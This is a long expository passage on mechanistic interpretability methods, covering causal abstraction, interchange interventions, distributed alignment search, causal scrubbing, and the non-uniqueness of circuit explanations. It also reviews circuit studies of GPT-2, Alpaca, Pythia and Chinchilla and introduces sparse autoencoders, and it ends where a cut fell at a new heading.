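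Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction that follows from this explanation. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted another mention of John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%. But the model still favored the right name 77% of the time when both names occurred twice, even though following the three steps literally would have left it no name to output. It must therefore be using something beyond the three steps. The researchers also barely examined the MLP layers, although the model couldn't do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

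*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied stricter statistical tests to six published circuits. For two of the circuits, deleting 20% of their connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

### Swapping the values of variables

Wang and colleagues assembled their explanation one attention head at a time. In causal abstraction, researchers instead start with an exact statement of the algorithm, then test whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does.

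Researchers first write the algorithm as a causal graph, a diagram of which values determine which others. Here $Y_1$ is whether the first pair matches, $Y_2$ is whether the second pair matches, and the answer is "true" if $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the same. Researchers then align each variable with a part of the network. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons should hold $Y_1$ and four others should hold $Y_2$.

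The third step is to copy a value from one input to another. In the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair matches. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes $Y_2$ from the source, both variables indicate a match, and the answer becomes "true". The researcher makes the same change in the network by running it on the base input with the four neurons for $Y_2$ set to the activity they had on the source input. The last step is to check whether the network also changes its answer to "true".

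The swap is a demanding test because both inputs have the answer "false", so a network that only copied the source's answer would still output "false".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For $N$ pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after the swap} = \text{algorithm's output after the swap}\big]$$

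where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. Geiger and colleagues' network passed every test, including all 6,561 combinations of a base and a source drawn from its 81 possible inputs.

Now imagine another network that also answers every ordinary input correctly, but whose supposed $Y_2$ neurons really hold the final answer. After a swap, it outputs the source's answer. With the base above, there are four kinds of source:

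| Source: first pair, second pair | Algorithm predicts | Network outputs | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| match, match | true | true | yes |
| match, no match | false | false | yes |
| no match, match | true | false | no |
| no match, no match | false | true | no |

The accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and it is the same for the other three kinds of base input. So a network that performs the task perfectly scores 50% on this hypothesis, as would neurons that had no effect at all. An interchange accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows what a wrong hypothesis would score.

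To set up the test, researchers need to know which parts of the model might hold each of the algorithm's variables. Stanford AI Lab, in *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, noted that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure that exists. A variable may also be spread over many neurons that also do other things. Suppose two neurons have activities (3, 1) on the base input and (0, 2) on the source input, and their sum carries the variable. Replacing either neuron's activity with its source value would change the difference between the neurons as well as the sum. The correct swap changes the sum from 4 to 2 and keeps the difference at 2, which gives (2, 0).

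Distributed alignment search automates this. It rotates the activation vector into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which coordinates to swap, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts $R$ so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, the researcher had to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns that number, and used it on a much larger model.

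### A price range in Alpaca

The model was Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Each prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, and then gave a price. With limits of $1.30 and $8.55, it should answer yes to $3.50 and no to $9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time when the limits were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart. It made more errors when the gap was smaller or larger, so Wu and colleagues left those cases out.

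The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, then searched for each algorithm's variables at seven of the model's 32 layers. One of the algorithms checks the price against both limits. A test for it might take a prompt with a price of $9.50, which is above the upper limit, and replace the value of "below the upper limit" with the value from a prompt with a price of $3.50. If the model uses this algorithm, its answer should change from no to yes.

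| Candidate algorithm | Variables to find in the model | Best interchange accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit first | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Check both limits separately | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the middle | Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
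| Treat the range as one unit | The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two fitted about as well as the model's own accuracy allowed, and the other two did not. The score can exceed 0.85 because a swap sometimes moves the model to a correct answer that it would otherwise have missed. The first two are nearly the same, differing only in that one makes the upper check part of the last step. The results therefore support separate comparisons with the limits over the midpoint and whole-range methods. The study doesn't explain how Alpaca compares two decimal numbers, which itself requires a procedure.

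A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional vector has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the search might have created a match instead of finding one. To check this, Wu and colleagues tested whether a rotation learned on one price range transferred to another. Accuracy was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. They also ran the search on a version of LLaMA with random weights, which can't do the task. The best accuracy there was 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero in the transfer checks.

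These controls make the result much more convincing than the 0.86 would be alone. Wu and colleagues still caution that even a score of 100% would show only that they had found a correct description of the model's causal structure, and there might be others. A low score also doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent, because the model might store its variables in a way that no rotation can isolate.

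### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test changes one or two variables and leaves the rest of the run alone, so anything else in the model that contributes to the answer can still do so. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it replaces, in a single run, all the activity that is replaceable according to the explanation.

Redwood Research explained the method with a network that reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing useful. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), researchers can replace A's activity with its activity from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. They can replace C's activity with its activity from a run on any input. Researchers start at the output and work back through the network,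 choosing a new random input at each point from those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

The main trial used a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. It had three layers with two attention heads each and was almost always right. An algorithm for this task must check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets, and that each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. The string "())(" passes the first check and fails the second. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that two heads carried the result of the first check and a third head carried the result of the second.

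The researchers measured how much of the network's performance survived, on a scale where 100% is the loss of the untouched network and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. Their first, simplified hypothesis recovered 88%. It left out their belief, from the earlier work, that the two counting heads also respond to whether the string starts with an opening bracket. Adding this raised the figure to 93%.

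| What the hypothesis specifies | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The roles of the three heads | 93% |
| Also how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| Also how the third head gets its information, but not the counting heads | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

More detailed versions of the explanation did worse, which is normal because each new detail permits more replacements and gives the test more chances to find a mistake. The 72% result corresponds to a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 a network would get by ignoring its input and always giving "balanced" the same suitable probability. The researchers acknowledged this but still thought the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network remains very confident when it is wrong, which raises the loss sharply.

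Scrubbing gave an even worse result for the simple account of the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. In this account, one head records the previous token and a later head looks for a match. It recovered only 35% in a two-layer model. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the later head compare three tokens in a row instead of one and by adding other routes for the information. Ablating the induction heads would have confirmed that they matter, but not shown how much the simple account left out.

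Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later suggested that this was partly because it makes explanations look bad, and he thought they deserved to. Another researcher replied that the method had worked well on very small models, where the rotation account of modular addition had held up when tested with it.

Language models may not use a single algorithm to match brackets. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found many attention heads and neurons that each make their own prediction. These components vary in reliability, and the model makes mistakes when the unreliable ones dominate. An explanation of such a model has to cover how the predictions combine, as well as the components that follow a sound rule.

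### Putting the tests in order

In a careful study, researchers list the procedures that could produce the same answers before they examine the model's internals. Todd and colleagues listed five strategies for their algebra network. For example, if a sequence contains both "dp = p" and "dc = c", the network can complete a second "dp =" by copying the earlier answer, or by working out from "dc = c" that d leaves other letters unchanged. They built a set of sequences to test each strategy, removing the facts that would allow copying when they wanted to test a different one. With 50 equations to learn from, the network scored 97% to 100% on four of the five sets and 60% on the set that required chaining several equations. They included only the four successful strategies in the patching stage.

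For a model that adds 36 and 59, the whole sequence might look like this:

1. **Choose a value on which the candidates disagree.** Column addition has a carried 1, and the method that combines an estimate with an exact last digit does not. The last digit itself is no use here. If a researcher replaces the 5 with the 3 from 31 + 52, both methods predict 93.
2. **Use probes to find places that might hold the carry.** Probes are cheap, and at this stage a false lead costs only time.
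3. **Patch those places in both directions.** This shows which of them affect the answer, and whether other parts can stand in for them.
4. **Swap the carry between sums.** With the carry from 31 + 52, the answer to 36 + 59 should become 85. The researcher should learn the alignment on one set of sums and test it on another, and run the same search for the rival method's variables and in a model with random weights.
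5. **Scrub the complete explanation.** This comes late because it needs a claim about every part that matters, including how the carry reaches the output.
6. **Predict something new, preferably a mistake.** An algorithm should account for the model's errors as well as its successes.

Todd and colleagues' copying head is an example of the last step. In some of their sequences, "ab" and "ba" have different answers, so a head that looks up one to answer the other will sometimes copy the wrong letter. More than 97% of the time, the head raised the score of the letter it was attending to, even when that letter was wrong.

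## Can a model pass these tests without using the algorithm?

A model can pass these tests without using the algorithm. Some networks pass the swap test for two incompatible algorithms, and networks with random weights have scored perfectly on it even though they can't do the task. Most such cases come from tiny networks or permissive versions of the tests, so they don't discredit every positive result, but researchers do have to rule out that a model passed for some other reason than using the algorithm.

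### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation, a property that statisticians call identifiability. They trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logic gates, including:

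- ($a$ OR $b$) AND NOT ($a$ AND $b$)
- ($a$ AND NOT $b$) OR ($b$ AND NOT $a$)

These are different algorithms. When both inputs are true, both inner brackets are true in the first algorithm and false in the second.

The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logic gate each neuron in these circuits could represent, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Part of the ambiguity comes from converting a neuron's activity, which can take any value, into true or false. If the activity is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are, the neuron computes OR with a cutoff of 0.5 and AND with a cutoff of 1.5.

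Starting from the algorithm didn't single out one explanation. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

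Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models do many tasks at once, so the counts for single-gate networks may exaggerate the problem for them. But a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in large models needs to show why.

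### Mappings that do the work themselves

A swap test needs a rule for reading the algorithm's variables off the network's activity, and a cleverly chosen rule can supply a variable that the network never computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with the same structure as the task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does.

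Suppose a network computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and separately computes $D_2$, the final answer, in one step from all four shapes. It then outputs $D_2$. No part of it holds $Y_2$, whether the second pair matches. But $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so a researcher can define $Y_2$ as "$D_1$ equals $D_2$". To swap in a value of $Y_2$ from another input, the researcher leaves $D_1$ alone and sets $D_2$ equal to $D_1$ for a match, or to its opposite for a mismatch. The network's output then always agrees with the algorithm's, so the interchange accuracy is 100%.

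Philosophers faced this problem long before language models. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too lenient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, in the modern test, exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented.

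Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activity, then any network that does a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activity at any layer;
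- at every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to lay out the algorithm's variables.

In outline, the argument is that the activity at a layer identifies the input, so a mapping can calculate from it whatever value the algorithm would hold at that point. After a swap, the mapping only has to convert the result into some pattern of activity that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. Neither step depends on how the network itself computes its output.

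Such a mapping might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and models from the open Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second of the two people named. The mapping was a neural network with up to eight layers. Only the two larger language models learned the task, yet interchange accuracy was 100% for models of every size before they were trained, when their weights were random. In the largest model, the eight-layer mapping scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

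When the researchers allowed only rotations, as in the Alpaca study, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This seems to favor insisting on rotations, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. There is growing evidence that models store some information in ways that no rotation can isolate, and even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had partly learned the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using rotations when there is reason to believe that the variable is stored in a way a rotation can isolate. Otherwise a researcher has to balance the accuracy of the mapping against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

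A more practical safeguard is to test the mapping on data unlike its training data. The flexible mappings worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that one learned from limited data will work on other data. If a mapping still works on new names or a new range of numbers, its success is much harder to attribute to the mapping's flexibility alone.

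### Directions that matter only when someone patches them

Rotations can mislead too. For example, a model that adds might have two neurons. The first is 1 when the sum involves a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could change the answer by ten, but it stays at 0 on every ordinary sum. So neither neuron passes information about the carry to the answer.

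Now a researcher swaps the direction in which both neurons increase together and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. The activities are (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source. After the swap, the activities in the base run are (0, 1). The second neuron is now active, which never happens in an ordinary run, and the answer changes as if the model had used the carry. Swapping both neurons in full would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. It is therefore suspicious when swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the full activity.

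Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 under the name "interpretability illusion", warning that a swap can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and others who work on distributed alignment search, the method that looks for such directions, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of their arguments was that explanations found this way still allow prediction and control. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to control the model, since the swap in the example does change the sum, but it doesn't explain how the model adds when nobody is intervening.

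### Backup heads

The tests can also miss a part that the model uses, because other parts make up for it when it is removed, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that removing a layer can trigger the same kind of self-repair in later layers, which they named the Hydra effect.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by a simple "what if" test her throw made no difference. The test gives the right answer if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

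The researchers do the same with attention heads. They patch one group of heads while holding some later parts of the model at their original values, so that those parts can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching measured an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which reverses their ranking. With the later parts held fixed, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60.

Their full method, JuntaLearner, also patches heads in sets. It keeps a score for each head, draws sets according to the scores, and raises the scores of heads whose sets had large effects. The sets start large and shrink during training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried it on five tasks in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. One of their measures was the damage that removing a circuit does to its own task minus the average damage to other tasks, with a maximum of 1.

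| Method | Average score | Lowest score on any task and model |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Without tuning for each task, the average gain over the old method was tiny. The clearer advantage was speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head took 97 minutes. Holding all the later parts fixed lowered the scores on two of the three models. Most of the benefit seems to come from patching heads in sets. The method doesn't yet solve the problem of backups in general.

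### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

If many circuits can pass the same test, two researchers who find different circuits may have found the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers made four sets of sequences, each from words in a different frequency range, from rare to very common, and a fifth from a mixture. They then used an automated method to remove connections that barely affected the output. They ran it three times for each model and set, which produced 75 circuits.

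Circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model, and circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped slightly more than circuits for words of different frequencies. This suggested that the circuits were specialised. But in the largest model, circuits from three runs of the method on words of the same frequency had only 21% to 27% of their connections in common, and a circuit from one run worked just as well on the data from another.

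To test for real specialisation, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. Specialised connections should mainly help with words of their own frequency. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on those words and by 73 points on the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

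One result seemed to contradict this. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger, and it didn't recur when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement. They concluded that the method finds one of a set of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the circuits in these models differed in both structure and function. The study could still have missed specialisation inside a single component or at particular token positions.

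The faithfulness scores of the same circuits depended heavily on how the researchers measured them. In the four larger models, the circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time when the activity on all other connections came from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers used average activity instead, accuracy across the five models fell to between 14% and 68%. When they set it to zero, accuracy in the three largest models fell to about chance. For the connections common to all five conditions, keeping everything that the selected components send out, rather than only the selected connections, raised the largest model's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

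Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the ablation method, and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour and whether removing it destroys the behaviour, such as the tests Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024.

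### Circuits that serve every task

Removing a circuit can ruin a model's performance on a task simply because the model needs those parts for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore adds two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning it has mostly the same parts from one prompt to the next, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than others.

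The study covered six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It used two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effects of all the parts of a model at once instead of patching each one, and it tried two sizes of part. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect. The circuit for a task was the set of parts selected for at least half of its prompts.

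| Parts | Method | Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

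Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific, while those made of neurons were specific but had very few neurons that recurred from prompt to prompt. For most tasks, these circuits would have passed the usual test, because removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size.

The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits of heads and layers for the same task overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG put the same 17 components in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

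Addition was a partial exception. Disabling the components that appeared in the addition circuit for every prompt, but not in another task's circuit, removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some components therefore seem largely specific to arithmetic, although this result doesn't show what they compute.

These results weaken the argument, often made by researchers, that two tasks share an algorithm if their circuits overlap. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the Mary-and-John task and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions. Overlap can just mean that both tasks need the same general-purpose parts. A lack of overlap doesn't establish that two circuits work differently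 either, as the Pythia study showed.

### Networks whose circuits are known

Researchers can test a method on a network whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The transformer is certain to run that program, but its weights look quite unlike trained ones. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of transformers trained to follow specified circuits, so their weights are more realistic.

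In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CircuitLasso on 16 synthetic networks from InterpBench and on the Mary-and-John task. CircuitLasso records a network's activity on many inputs and uses regression to find which parts predict which later parts, without intervening on the network. The researchers scored each method by counting the differences between the circuit it found and the true one. CircuitLasso did about as well as two methods based on estimated patching effects, with far less computation. However, this kind of score covers only the connections between parts, so a method could get them all right without showing what the parts compute.

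The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on ordinary language models. Nobody knows these models' true circuits, so the benchmark's circuit track measures how much of the full model's performance circuits of various sizes recover. One of its two summary scores rewards a circuit for outperforming the full model, while the other penalises any departure from the full model's performance in either direction. The choice of score can change which method ranks higher. Across twelve combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method totalled 9.1 on the second score (converted so that higher is better), compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution, a rival method. Matryoshka Attribution did better on the first score, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model.

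Good results on the benchmark also may not carry over to other tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average on the benchmark. But on their copying task, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while circuits of the same size from their own method recovered 79% to 99%.

### What a researcher can claim after a positive result

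Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model that seems to hold the carried 1 in 36 + 59. Swapping it changes the answer from 95 to 85, and the swap works equally well on sums not used in the search. The same search fails in a model with random weights, and swapping all the activity there has at least as large an effect as swapping the direction alone.

The researcher can then claim that, on sums like these, later parts of this model use a value at that place as a carry. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't add only by looking up memorised answers, or only by combining an estimate with an exact last digit. It doesn't show that the model has no other way of reaching the answer, that it works out the carry from the last digits as a person would, or that it adds four-digit numbers in the same way. To rule out another way of reaching the answer, the researcher would also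 have to account for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires this, but interchange accuracy, as usually measured, does not.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or change a model's answers on familiar inputs could likewise accept rival explanations of a network. But two explanations that make the same predictions for every two-digit sum may make different ones for four-digit sums, and then it matters which is right. Researchers can find out by testing the model on inputs, or with interventions, where the predictions differ.

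## What had been established about large models by the end of 2024?

By the end of 2024, researchers had extracted millions of features from two frontier models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, and could sensibly label many of them. They knew much less about how the models used those features. Most of the circuits and algorithms that researchers had described in detail came from much smaller models doing narrow tasks.

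### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

Google DeepMind made the most ambitious attempt to find a circuit in a large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The model answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to output the right letter.

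Answering a multiple-choice question takes both knowledge and a small algorithm. Once the model has selected an answer, it has to find the letter in front of that answer and output it. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose correctly 32% of the time when the researchers scored the texts of the answers, but only 26% when they scored the letters, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% on texts and 68% on letters. It was also the only version to do better than chance on artificial questions that required no knowledge, such as which of four options is the word "concent". The researchers therefore couldn't have studied this ability in the smaller versions. They looked only at how Chinchilla gets from the answer to the letter, not at how it determines the right answer.

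Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the right letter relative to the other three. Just 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the activity of all 45 with their activity on a second question, the model mostly gave the second question's letter, which is good evidence that the choice of letter is localised in these components.

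The heads fell into four rough groups, according to where they attended from the last position in the prompt:

- **Correct letter heads** attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score.
- **Single letter heads** mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four letters.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

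An earlier "content gatherer" head brings information from the text of the right answer to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it to find that answer. So Chinchilla's success seems to come partly from a general procedure and partly from heads that couldn't solve the task individually.

The researchers studied how the correct letter heads direct their attention when choosing a letter. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, and it attends most where the two match. These vectors have 128 dimensions, but three directions were enough for this task. Along these three, the keys for A, B, C and D sat at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed roughly towards the corner for the right answer. The researchers guessed that the directions encode a place in a list, so if the second answer is right, the query would encode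 "second item" and match the key at B. They wrote this procedure out as a few lines of code.

The three directions apparently combine general information about list position with something specific to the letters A to D. Changing the punctuation between the answers or deleting the introductory sentence made no difference. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

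Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that the claim about the algorithm was therefore only partly right. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. They thought short programs might still be useful as coarse descriptions, but that a detailed account probably has to be given in terms of the vectors and matrices.

### Do the same circuits recur in larger models?

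If large models use the same algorithms as small ones, researchers can save themselves a lot of trouble by studying the small ones. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this on the Pythia family. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training, and tested behaviour alone in models with up to 12 billion. There were four tasks:

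| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Later year | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 |
| Pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

For each task, an automated method (EAP-IG) found the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLP layers in the circuit ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the year task.

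The researchers examined the algorithm itself only for the indirect object task. In the 160-million-parameter model they found a circuit with three steps, much like the one in GPT-2 small. For each step, they then measured the effect of the heads that were supposed to carry it out as a share of the effect of all the heads that could have influenced it. The shares were generally above 50% in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the final step.

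The smallest of these models, unlike the others, had no duplicate token heads in its circuit. The negative name mover heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, because there they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name.

Individual heads also changed function during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training text and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the measurements of the three steps stayed stable. An algorithm can evidently persist when the heads that carry it out change, which is a good reason to separate claims about which algorithm a model uses from claims about which components implement it.

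This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about frontier models. The largest model in the circuit analysis was 25 times smaller than Chinchilla. The measurements only checked whether known steps still mattered, so they could have missed a second procedure that a larger model had added alongside them. All four tasks were also easy enough that larger models hardly did better than small ones, so larger models had little to gain from doing anything new. Tigges and colleagues thought that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, might well show different trends.

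### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the Chinchilla study, finding the important heads was easier than working out what information they passed to one another. Researchers can approach the second problem with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Let $x$ be the activation vector at one token position. The first half of the autoencoder calculates how active each feature $i$ is, and the second half adds up the features' directions $d_i$ to rebuild the vector:

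$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants to minimise the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, weighted by $\lambda$.

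Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4), $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 3 and 4, at a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, or from the third alone, with strength 5, at a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Training therefore favours using one feature. It also favours setting that feature's strength slightly too low, because a strength of 4.95 reduces the loss to 0.4975. This effect, called shrinkage, makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active features are.

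The autoencoder learns its features without researchers specifying them in advance. Researchers or a language model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Autoencoders for frontier models

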